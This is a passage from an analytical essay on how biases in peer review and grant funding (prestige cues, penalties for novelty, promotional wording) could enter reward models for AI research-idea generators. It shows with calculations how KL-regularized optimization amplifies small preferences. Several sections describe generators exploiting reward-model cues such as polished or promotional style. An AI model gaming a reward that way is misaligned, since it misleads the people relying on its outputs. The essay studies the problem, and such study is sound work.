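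A reviewer who used the record only as evidence of quality would rely on it less after learning more about the paper, but the models showed little sign of doing so. The average gap was 0.39 points when they read only the abstract, and 0.32 when they also read the introduction or when they read the full main text. This looks more like bias than inference, unless the extra pages gave the models little information about quality. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same set-up.

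They also cite tests by Pataranutaporn and others in 2025 and by Vasu and others in 2026, in which language models favored recognized authors and prestigious institutions. All of these tests gave the model information about reputation. Research proposals seldom have an author line, but they can mention a famous group whose method they extend, and a generator could learn to add such mentions.

### How prestige gets into anonymous text

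Suppose the training label for a piece of research equals its value $q$, plus a bonus $c$ for each unit of its authors' status $s$, plus random error. A reward model that sees only the text $x$ can at best learn

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}[q \mid x] + c\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$$

The second term is the bonus multiplied by the status that the text suggests. When anonymous text contains clues to status, the model learns to reward them. Without such clues, this term would be the same for every proposal and would cancel out of every comparison, so prestige would only add noise to the labels.

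Citation counts used as labels already reflect prestige, and small early advantages can grow. Two equally good papers, one from a famous group, might have ten and five citations after a year, with the famous group's paper ahead. If each new citation goes to one of the two with a probability proportional to the citations it already has, the two-to-one ratio persists on average, so when the papers have 300 citations between them, the expected counts are 200 and 100. This process is called cumulative advantage. Tong and colleagues' method, which labels the more-cited paper as better, would prefer the famous group's paper about nine times in ten. Reviewers' decisions feed the same process because, as Sun and colleagues note, acceptance at a prestigious conference probably brings a paper more citations. If a famous name helped the paper get in, its later citations will seem to confirm the reviewers'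 judgment.

Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software identified who wrote anonymized papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. A short proposal reveals less than a full paper, but a reward model can favor prestigious groups without identifying the author, by rewarding features that are more common in those groups' work. A plan to train a large model from scratch suggests a group with a great deal of computing power. Some topics are concentrated in a few laboratories, and some vocabulary is used mainly by people who trained together. These clues are plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how much each adds to a reward model's scores.

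Raters who never see a name can respond to such features too. In Zhao and colleagues' data on more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions even when no preprint had appeared before the decision. Across the full ten-tier ranking, ratings rose by about 0.45 points for these papers, compared with 0.64 for papers already online when review began. This suggests that perhaps 70% of the relation remains when names are hidden, though authors who post early may differ in other ways. Better research could account for all of the 0.45 points, but so could a preference for large experiments and familiar vocabulary, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

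### What journal tiers teach a model

The journal-tier study by Gong and colleagues pairs labels that reflect prestige with text that does not reveal its source. For management, the experts on the research team assigned 19 journals to four tiers based on the hierarchy that tenure committees and editorial boards recognize. For the other seven social sciences, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and the journal lists that tenure committees use.

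In management, the models were trained on 4,479 anonymous pitches and tested on 120 newer ones, 30 from each of four tiers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best model had only four billion parameters and reached 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of the 48 editors. Across fields, the accuracy of the best model in each ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

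The model scored higher than the editors, but the comparison was biased in its favor. The survey asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, and Gong and colleagues marked those ratings against the tier of the journal that had published the article. The model had trained on thousands of examples labeled with those tiers. An editor who correctly rated an idea from a minor journal as good would be marked wrong. The editors' score also covers only the 89 pitches on which one answer won the vote outright, while the model's covers all 120.

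Near-chance scores before training don't establish Gong and colleagues' claim that the trained models rely on more than surface cues. Training can teach a model which cues go with which tier as easily as it can teach it to recognize quality. Untrained models also didn't always score near chance. When shown two pitches together and asked which came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after, where guessing would give 50%, so much of the information was already available to it before training.

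A more informative test shortened the pitches by removing much of the theoretical framing, methodological detail and language about the article's contribution. The accuracy of a trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have depended heavily on how authors presented their ideas. The larger one used something that remains in a brief statement, which could be the quality of the idea or merely its topic. In a separate trial, listing journals by name in the prompt led untrained models to match pitches to journals by style and topic, without assessing the idea.

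High accuracy doesn't show whether the models learned to recognize research value or prestige. For example, if one style of theorizing appears in 60% of pitches from top journals and 40% of pitches from lower ones, and there are equal numbers of each, a model that predicts "top" whenever it sees the style will be right 60% of the time. This is true whether the style leads to better research or editors merely associate it with leading departments. Telling the two apart would require a measure of research value that doesn't depend on the journal, such as whether the findings replicate.

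The age of the training data also matters. A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles, and it used the top label about 50% more often than it should have. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards at the journals. Changing fashions in topics could also contribute. The researchers also warn that models trained on journal tiers may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms.

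## Preference for consensus, familiar topics and safe projects

Researchers often complain that reviewers favor safe, conventional projects. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, quote a former NIH director who agreed and recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as too remote from reality. People remember that story because Fermi was right, and there is no comparable record of the strange papers that reviewers were right to reject.

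Consensus bias is hard to test for because a reviewer could give an unusual proposal a low score for any of four reasons, including having correctly judged the proposal to be weak.

### Four reasons for a low score

A reviewer may dislike novelty itself. One test is to give her two proposals with the same chance of success and the same payoff, only one of which combines methods that nobody has combined before. If she scores the novel proposal lower, its unfamiliarity must be the reason.

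Aversion to risk is different from aversion to novelty, because familiar projects can be risky too. A huge trial of a well-known drug may find nothing. Suppose a reviewer is comparing two familiar projects. One is certain to be worth 5. The other has a 10% chance of being worth 60 and is otherwise worthless, so it is worth 6 on average. A reviewer who prefers the first is averse to risk rather than novelty.

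A funder could test whether reviewers favor fashionable topics by showing the same proposal to similar reviewers before and after its topic became popular. This test works only if nobody learned anything new about the proposal's promise in between. Reviewers who follow fashion can also favor novel and risky work when a new topic is popular.

Or the reviewer may be right that the idea would probably fail. A funder could test this by funding unusual and ordinary proposals that received the same scores and comparing the results. If both kinds do equally well on average, reviewers marked the unusual ones down by about the right amount. If the unusual ones do better, reviewers marked them down too far.

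Most of the evidence concerns novelty and risk. Evidence on fashion is more indirect. For example, Gong and colleagues found that a model trained on older articles did worse at predicting the journal tiers of new ones.

### Medical proposals and randomly assigned reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report on a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease, which they helped to run at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals, and 142 researchers at the school each scored about 15 of them, chosen at random, without knowing who had written them. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. A proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

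After adjustment for topic, length, layout and the author's record, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and among the least novel ones, a little more novelty raised scores. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) argues similarly that some novelty helps research and development projects get funding, but that selection panels find too much of it hard to appreciate.

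The adjusted novelty penalty of 2.67 points is less certain than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues randomized which reviewers read which proposals, but they couldn't randomize novelty. Without adjustment, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The adjusted figure also relies on 689 scores of proposals from the host university. At about 14 scores each, that is roughly 50 proposals, which isn't many for separating the effect of novelty from the effects of topic and style. However, adding further controls hardly changed the estimate.

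Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals might be worth less on average. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), attributed only a minority of the penalty for novelty to reviewers' doubts about feasibility. Reviewers may also have doubted, perhaps correctly, that the work would matter if it succeeded.

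The random assignment of reviewers shows clearly that they were harsher on proposals close to their own research, scoring the closest pairings about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. They contrast the result with Danielle Li's analysis of NIH committees, in which applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win funding. But those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications openly, whereas the medical school's review was blind. Although the medical school's reviewers were harsher on topics they knew well, the proposals furthest from the existing literature seem to have scored worst.

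### Journals that accepted novel papers more often

For finished papers, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals favored novelty. They studied about 27,000 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals, and measured novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers were roughly neutral toward novelty. The preference came mainly from editors, who accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often even when the reviews were equally favorable.

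The same data also show a preference for familiar work. Each paper's novelty score was based on its most unusual pairs of references, and its conventionality score on its typical pair, so a paper could score high on both. The acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of papers than for the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* itself tended to favor less conventional papers. Overall, these journals seem to have preferred papers that included a few unusual combinations but were otherwise conventional.

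Missing data could have inflated the result for novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually score a paper only if some journal eventually published it, so they had no score for about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected. If novel papers were more likely than others to go unpublished after rejection, the remaining data would overstate journals' preference for novelty. The team got similar results for a smaller set of *Cell* submissions whose original manuscripts they had, which makes this bias less likely. Novel papers may also face longer delays. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study by Liang, Mao and Li of some 700,000 publications, in which journals took longer to handle more novel papers. The delay could reflect resistance to novelty, or unusual work may just take longer to check.

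There is also little evidence that machine learning reviewers generally dislike novelty. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that ICLR scores were practically unrelated to disruptiveness, and Si and colleagues' reviewers preferred the AI's unexecuted ideas, which they also rated as more novel.

### Why proposals and finished papers differ

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that a model by Gross and Bergstrom could explain why grant reviewers penalize novelty and journals don't. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it beforehand. The results in a finished paper can overcome that doubt, but reviewers judge a proposal before there are any results.

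Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and values its confirmation at 10. She gives a more familiar hypothesis a 60% chance and values its confirmation at 3. The proposals have expected values of 1.0 and 1.8, so she funds the familiar one. If both hypotheses are later convincingly confirmed, the resulting papers are worth 10 and 3 to her, so she prefers the surprising one. These two choices are consistent, and if her probabilities are accurate, neither is biased.

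The results may also differ partly because the studies measured novelty differently. The penalty in the medical competition fell mainly on proposals with the largest share of keyword pairs new to the literature. The journal study divided all papers into fifths by how unusual their combinations of references were, and unusual combinations have mostly appeared before. In a third data set, covering articles from all fields published in 2001, 89% contained no new pairing of cited journals. The top fifth of journal submissions may therefore include many papers that were only moderately novel.

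Whether a reward model favors or penalizes surprising ideas could therefore depend on where its labels come from. A model trained on ratings of proposals may learn to give surprising ideas lower scores. If a model is trained on reviews of finished papers, like that of Yu and colleagues, the surprising claims in its training data all come with results, so it might overrate such claims in proposals that have no results yet.

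### When reviewers see one another's scores

Panels usually discuss proposals before settling on a score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals in two medical research competitions. After evaluators scored a proposal, the researchers usually showed them invented scores, attributed to other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points on scales of eight or nine points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

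This asymmetry hurts proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose one proposal gets a 3 and a 7 from two reviewers, and another gets two 5s, so both average 5. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and react as the evaluators did, the 7 falls to 6.24 and the 3 rises to 3.45. The divisive proposal now averages 4.85, while the other stays at 5.

A loss of 0.15 points is small and uncertain. Evaluators whose initial scores were very high or very low could hardly see scores more extreme than their own. Among evaluators who started in the middle, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference grew to 0.40 when Lane and colleagues compared each evaluator's reactions across proposals.

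The experiment also didn't vary how novel the proposals were. Lane and colleagues call a choice conservative if it favors proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses, which is closer to risk aversion than to dislike of novelty. Labels that raters settle on after discussion, like some of those Baig and colleagues collected, could contain this kind of bias.

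### How pooling raters can penalize contested ideas

Combining raters' choices can produce a conservative reward model even if the raters never talk to one another. Suppose they score a safe idea and a contested one as follows.

| Share of raters | Safe idea | Contested idea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 | Safe |
| 40% | 6 | 10 | Contested |
| Average score | 6 | 7 | |

The contested idea has the higher average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons therefore scores the safe idea about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A comparison records which idea a rater prefers but not by how much, so a one-point preference for the safe idea counts as much as a four-point preference for the contested one. If the label is instead the majority choice of five raters, the safe idea wins 68% of the time and its lead grows to 0.77.

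The pooled model can be more conservative than any of its raters. Suppose there are many contested ideas, and each appeals to a different 40% of raters. Every rater then loves 40% of the contested ideas and finds the rest slightly worse than the safe ones. If her ratings average 7 for contested ideas and 6 for safe ones, she would rather fund only contested ideas than only safe ones. The pooled model still ranks every contested idea below every safe one, because 60% of raters slightly prefer the safe idea in each comparison.

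Pooling can also favor contested ideas. If 60% of raters give an idea 7 and 40% give it 1, it beats a safe idea that everyone rates 6 in most comparisons, despite averaging 4.6. Pooled comparisons favor whichever idea the majority prefers, even if the preference is slight. They become conservative only when unusual ideas tend to have a few strong supporters and many mild doubters.

Numerical ratings keep some information about strength of preference, but scales have a ceiling. If the scale went high enough for the enthusiastic 40% to give the contested idea a 20, its average would be 11. On a ten-point scale, its average is 7, and it loses to an idea that everyone rates 8. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, regard averaging as one explanation for funders' conservatism, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

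It isn't clear how common such ideas are. Neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed more about novel work, so pooling is unlikely to explain the novelty penalty in the medical competition. The ideas that pooling penalizes may not be especially novel either. Some training methods explicitly model disagreement among raters, which can preserve a minority's enthusiasm.

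### Novel papers and late recognition

Labels based on citations don't rely on raters' opinions of proposals, but counting citations too early can introduce a similar bias. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 661,643 research articles published in 2001 for 15 years. They classed a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for new pairings of cited journals, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas.

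When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than papers with no new pairings to be among the most-cited 1% in their field. From the fourth year, they were more likely to be in that group, and the gap then grew. After 15 years, their odds were 57% higher. For example, a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann described a microscope that slices and photographs tissue automatically. The paper has since become important for mapping the brain, but it didn't enter the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

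The eventual success of highly novel papers came from citations in other fields. These papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage within their own. A reward model trained on the judgments of specialists in a paper's own field could therefore miss much of its value.

Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same period, so neither paper in a pair has had much longer to collect citations. This doesn't help a recent paper whose recognition will come late. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factors (average recent citations per article) were about 17% lower than those of comparable papers, so journal tiers that follow impact factor would also tend to rank novel work lower.

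### Whether caution is efficient

A funder pays for many projects, so their combined value matters more than whether any one of them succeeds. A defender of expert caution could argue that reviewers save money by rejecting unusual ideas, since most of them fail. This may be a good reason to expect any one project to fail, but the projects could still be worth funding as a group.

A set of 100 safe projects, each worth 1, is worth 100 in total, while 100 unusual projects that each have a 5% chance of being worth 30, and are otherwise worthless, are worth 150 on average. About 95 of the unusual projects will fail, but if their outcomes are independent, they will be worth more in total than the safe ones about 74% of the time. If their chance of success were 3%, they would be worth only 90 on average, and the safe projects would be the better choice. The break-even point is about 3.3%. Reviewers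 probably can't tell a 3% chance from a 5% one, and knowing that most unusual ideas fail doesn't help them choose, because most would fail at either rate.

Wang and colleagues' data suggest that novelty increases citations on average, though the real differences are much smaller than in this example. Highly novel papers received about 16% more citations than comparable papers with no new pairings. Their chance of reaching the top 1% was about 1.6% instead of 1%, and their chance of landing in the bottom tenth was about 11% instead of 10%.

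These figures leave out projects that failed before publication. If highly novel projects reached publication 14% less often than others, and unpublished projects were worth nothing, their lead in average citations would disappear. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pairing only if another paper used it within three years, which favors ideas that caught on, although they tested how much their main results depended on such choices. So reviewers may be right to be cautious about novel proposals.

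Even if the unusual projects are the better investment, a reward model trained on comparisons may not learn that they are. In the example with a 5% chance of success, a reviewer who knew the odds and was asked which of two projects would probably turn out better should always name the safe one, and she would be right 95% of the time. Replacing her opinion with measured results wouldn't help, because the safe project would still win 95% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model would score it 2.9 points higher. Tong and colleagues' reward model is likewise trained without information on whether the winning paper had ten more citations or ten thousand more.

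The question raters answer therefore matters as much as their attitude to risk, and it also matters whose risk they have in mind. A doctoral student with time for only one project has good reason to prefer a safe one, and her adviser may recommend it for that reason. A reward model trained on such advice would apply the same caution to thousands of proposals, including those for a funder who could easily afford 95 failures.

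## How human scientists write for reviewers

Scientists were writing to please expert judges long before anyone trained a model to do it. Applicants can revise and resubmit failed grant proposals, and students learn to write proposals by reading successful ones. Over many rounds, this amounts to optimization against expert evaluators. The results appear in decades of abstracts and applications, though most of the evidence concerns wording because it is much easier to count adjectives than to judge ideas.

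### The growth of promotional words

Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched the titles and abstracts of all PubMed records from 1974 to 2014 for 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The share of records containing any of these words rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014, almost a ninefold increase. The share containing any of 25 negative words rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, and the use of neutral words did not increase. In published books, use of the same positive words grew by 46% between 1975 and 2009.

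Longer records explain much of the ninefold increase, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. The linguistics blog Language Log found that only 40.4% of the 1975 records had an abstract, compared with 85.8% in 2014. The positive words rose from 292 to 1,152 uses per million words, or about fourfold. Some of these uses weren't praise. "Bright" usually described light or color, and "supportive" often came before "care".

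Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, took more account of context. They started with the adjectives whose frequency had changed between 1985 and 2020 in 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications. Two of them read samples of each adjective in use. They counted it as promotional if, in more than 30% of cases, they could delete it or substitute a neutral word without losing information. Of the 139 adjectives that qualified, 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% to 97%, and their combined frequency rose by about 7,000 uses per million words. Adjectives in general had not become more frequent, so the promotional ones had replaced others.

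The researchers were likely to find growth with this method because they judged each adjective by its use in 2020. A promotional word that had fallen out of use by then had little chance of making the list. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024) applied the list to 112,916 abstracts from another field in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, and found that 87 of the adjectives had become more common and 40 less common. Even so, the average number of these adjectives per abstract rose from 1.1 in 1985 to 2.6 in 2020.

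### Promotional language and funding

Millar and colleagues studied only successful applications, so they couldn't tell whether the promotional words helped. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the full text of both funded and rejected applications. They had 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). About one word in 100 was on the list of 139 promotional words. At the foundation, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for factors including the applicant's record and the proposal's length and readability. At the two American agencies, the odds were about 34% higher.

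An extra percentage point would double the usual density of promotional words, so these figures exaggerate the difference between typical proposals. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, put the standard deviation of that density at about 0.4 points. One standard deviation therefore adds about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale that reward models use, enough to raise the foundation's average success rate from 16.8% to 19%. In the raw NIH data, promotional words made up 0.93% of funded applications and 0.89% of unfunded ones, a difference of three or four words in an application of average length. Qiu and colleagues are largely the same team as Peng and colleagues and seem to have used many of the same applications, so their results aren't independent confirmation.

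Even three or four extra words can add up if applicants copy the winners. About a fifth of these NIH applications succeeded, so the density of promotional words was about 0.032 percentage points higher in successful applications than in the average one. If each year's applicants fully matched the previous year's winners, the density would rise by 1.1 points in 35 years. Millar and colleagues measured an increase of about 0.7 points, so applicants would have needed to close a little over 60% of the gap each year.

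This calculation is rough because it applies one university's gap to the whole period, compares full applications with abstracts, and ignores other changes in the language. The growth of promotional language also doesn't prove presentation bias. If the strongest applicants happened to use promotional words, copying would spread them even if reviewers had no preference for them.

### Signaling or inflation

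Peng and colleagues argue that promotional words can help communicate real innovation. They scored the innovativeness of each of the foundation's proposals by how unusual its combinations of references were. The median score was 8.0, and an extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a score 1.4 points higher. Perhaps applicants write "unprecedented" more often when it is true, so reviewers who respond to the word are using real information.

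But the link is weak. Proposals with one standard deviation more promotional words score only about 0.56 points higher on innovativeness, while proposals typically differ from the median by about 6 points. Innovativeness also didn't predict funding. If reviewers rewarded promotional words because those words indicated innovation, more innovative proposals should have been funded more often, unless the measure misses the kind of innovation that reviewers value.

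Peng and colleagues also found that grants with more promotional words led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 at a promotional-word density of 1% and 8.6 at 2%. This is limited evidence of quality because journal editors and reviewers judge wording too. Promotional language seems to carry over from applications into papers. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found that 133 of the 139 adjectives had become more common in 2,394,480 journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded research.

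To study how promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms, such as "necessary" for "critical". Replacing all of them lowered measured positive sentiment in about nine-tenths of the NIH and NSF proposals. However, the sentiment scores came from a language model, not reviewers, and removing positive words naturally makes a text less positive. When the team used both sentiment and promotional words to predict funding at the foundation, only the promotional words made a significant difference. A generally positive tone, as the model measured it, therefore doesn't seem to explain why promotional words are associated with funding.

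Separating signaling from inflation would take a two-part experiment. First, researchers would rewrite each proposal in plain language without changing its content, and randomly assign reviewers to read the original or the plain version. The difference in scores would be the bonus for wording. Second, a funder would support the proposals regardless of their scores, and experts would judge the results without seeing the original text. The researchers would then check whether proposals with more promotional originals turned out better than others whose plain versions scored the same.

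Suppose promotional wording raises a proposal's score by 0.5 points, but proposals that use it turn out only 0.2 points better than others that score the same when plainly worded. The wording then carried some information about quality, but reviewers gave it 0.3 points too much. None of these studies measured both the effect on scores and the difference in how proposals turn out. Measuring only the effect on scores would be fairly cheap, and would at least establish whether the words affect reviewers. Measuring how proposals turn out is expensive, and the result might not last, because once applicants learn that a word raises scores, those with weaker ideas have a reason to use it too.

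### When anyone can produce polished prose

Polished prose is evidence of strong work only if researchers with weak work find it harder to produce. Suppose half of all papers are strong, and that 60% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are polished. A polished paper then has a 67% chance of being strong. If language models raise those shares to 90% and 85%, the chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for any paper.

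Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found an even larger change. They studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 in three repositories, covering the natural sciences, biology and the social sciences. They detected language model use by comparing each abstract's vocabulary with the vocabulary of abstracts written before 2023 and of versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Authors who adopted language models went on to post 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository.

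Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of language model use, and less likely if they did. Promotional language showed the same pattern. So did reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, which are a useful check because many of the recent preprints had had little time to get published.

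Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often hides weak work. But they measured merit by reviewers' scores and publication decisions, and complex papers written with a language model did worse on both, so the prose doesn't seem to have fooled those reviewers. The reversal could also be due more to the authors than to the prose. The detection method probably misses people who heavily edit a model's text, so among the papers it catches, the most complex ones may be those whose authors edited least. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, and models have changed a lot since mid-2024. They also warn that as writing becomes a weaker sign of merit, reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would replace one bias with another.

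Language models may also be affecting the content of proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined confidential NSF and NIH applications from two American universities, along with public records of all awards. Among proposals by the same investigator, those with stronger signs of language-model use tended to be closer to work the agency had recently funded. An increase in use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop of 4 to 5 percentile points in the distinctiveness of awarded projects. At the NIH, the same increase was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, but at the NSF there was no significant difference.

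Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in distinctiveness. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the average distinctiveness hardly changed. That suggests that the ideas themselves had become more conventional, but not that language models caused the change. An investigator might use a model for routine proposals and write the more unusual ones herself. The study also doesn't establish that NIH applications succeeded because they were closer to earlier awards.

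### Where the comparison with machines fails

A scientist who wins a grant has to do the work. If she promises too much, she may spend years on a project that can't succeed, and later panels may remember. An idea generator doesn't have to carry out its proposals, so it can promise too much without facing these consequences. In Si and colleagues' experiment, for example, some AI proposals included more work than anyone would carry out. The reward model also has no record of earlier broken promises unless developers build one in.

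Scientists also get much less feedback than a generator does in training. Peng and colleagues report that scientists spend 66 of their 260 working days a year on getting funding, and they receive few decisions in return. A generator receives scores for thousands of proposals and can learn from differences too small for any applicant to notice. It has no curiosity or favorite problem to hold it back, but the KL penalty does. Human applicants face nothing quite like that penalty, though habit and the conventions of their field may have a similar effect.

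Human judges can also adapt. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of the NIH abstracts, and Millar and colleagues suggest that it was coming to mean little more than "new". Linguists call this semantic bleaching. The Scientist quoted Vinkers making a similar point: "If everything is 'robust' and 'novel,' then there is no distinction." As a word loses meaning, reviewers will probably give less credit for it. A fixed reward model gives the same bonus however common the word becomes, which is one reason trained models can exploit style further than people do.

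### Training on text that reviewers have already shaped

Language models learn from published papers and, as Qian and colleagues note, public records of funded projects. Rejected applications usually stay confidential, but their absence probably has little effect on the wording models learn, since funded and unfunded applications differ by only a few promotional words. The growth of promotional language over decades matters more, because a model trained on recent abstracts will learn that a normal description of research contains words like "critical" and "innovative".

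If the base generator's text already reads like a successful grant application, optimization may add few promotional words. An experiment would then find little amplification, even though the output is full of such words.

Reward models have a different problem, because what a feature indicates about a paper's quality can change after training. In the earlier example, polish was twice as common among strong papers as among weak ones, so it was worth 0.69 points on the logarithmic scale. Once language models have raised the share of polished papers to 90% among strong papers and 85% among weak ones, polish is worth only 0.06. A reward model fitted to the older papers will still add 0.69 for polish, even when scoring a generator that can produce it effortlessly. Newer reviews would help correct this, although reviewers' scores for papers written with GPT-3.5 may be a poor guide to text from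 later models.

A reward model trained on citations might learn a different style, favoring longer and denser abstracts whether or not the research in them is any better. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common writing advice against citations and found that following half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. This seems to conflict with Cortes and Lawrence's suggestion that clear papers are easier to cite.

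Proposals written with language models are now entering the public record too. If the pattern that Qian and colleagues found continues, future base generators will learn from funded projects that are already more similar to earlier ones, even before anyone optimizes those generators against a reward model.

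## How optimization amplifies a small preference

An exact formula describes the generator that best balances high scores against the KL penalty. It gives the probability that this generator would write any given idea, so we can use it to calculate how optimization changes a mild preference that the reward model has learned.

### The ideal optimized generator

Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base generator answers a given request with idea $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for that idea. Training looks for the probabilities $p(y)$ that maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

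$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. The first step puts both sums under one logarithm:

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{p(y)}$$

The top of the fraction looks like a set of probabilities, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, fixes that:

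$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Substituting this back turns the objective into $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p_\beta$, so $p_\beta$ is the generator that maximizes the objective. It gives each idea its base probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

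$Z$ cancels out when we compare two ideas. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the ratio of their probabilities is the base generator's ratio multiplied by $e$ to the power of β times the difference in reward. A steady difference in reward therefore affects probability exponentially.

### From a 62% preference to 99% of ideas

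Suppose that raters choose the more familiar of two equally valuable ideas 62% of the time, and the reward model learns this preference exactly, as a reward gap of 0.5. The base generator writes familiar ideas 40% of the time, and apart from that gap, familiar and unfamiliar ideas have the same distribution of rewards.

The base odds of a familiar idea are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Each unit of β multiplies them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, so the odds grow exponentially with β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.10, and familiar ideas make up 52% of the output. Their share rises to 83% at β = 4 and 99% at β = 10, even though the raters are no more biased and the reward model has no fitting error.

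At β = 10, the KL penalty is too small to prevent this change. Going from 40% to 99% familiar ideas raises the average reward by 0.30 and produces a KL divergence of 0.86. The penalty is a tenth of that divergence, or 0.09, which is well below the gain in reward. At β = 1, the penalty would be the full 0.86, and the generator stops at 52%.

These values of β aren't extreme by current standards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which means a β of 1,000. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one idea about $10^{43}$ times as probable as another that was equally likely at the start. Training has limited computing power and may stop far short of the ideal generator, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

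A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example of eight equally good proposals, GRPO's rescaling turned a half-point bonus into a gap of about 2.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may also in effect penalize the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base generator's ideas instead of the optimized generator's. This would change the formula for the ideal generator. If every familiar idea scored 0.5 and every other idea scored 0, familiar ideas would then make up 52% of its output at β = 1, 76% at β = 4 and 89% at β = 10. Optimization still amplifies the preference under this penalty, but more slowly.

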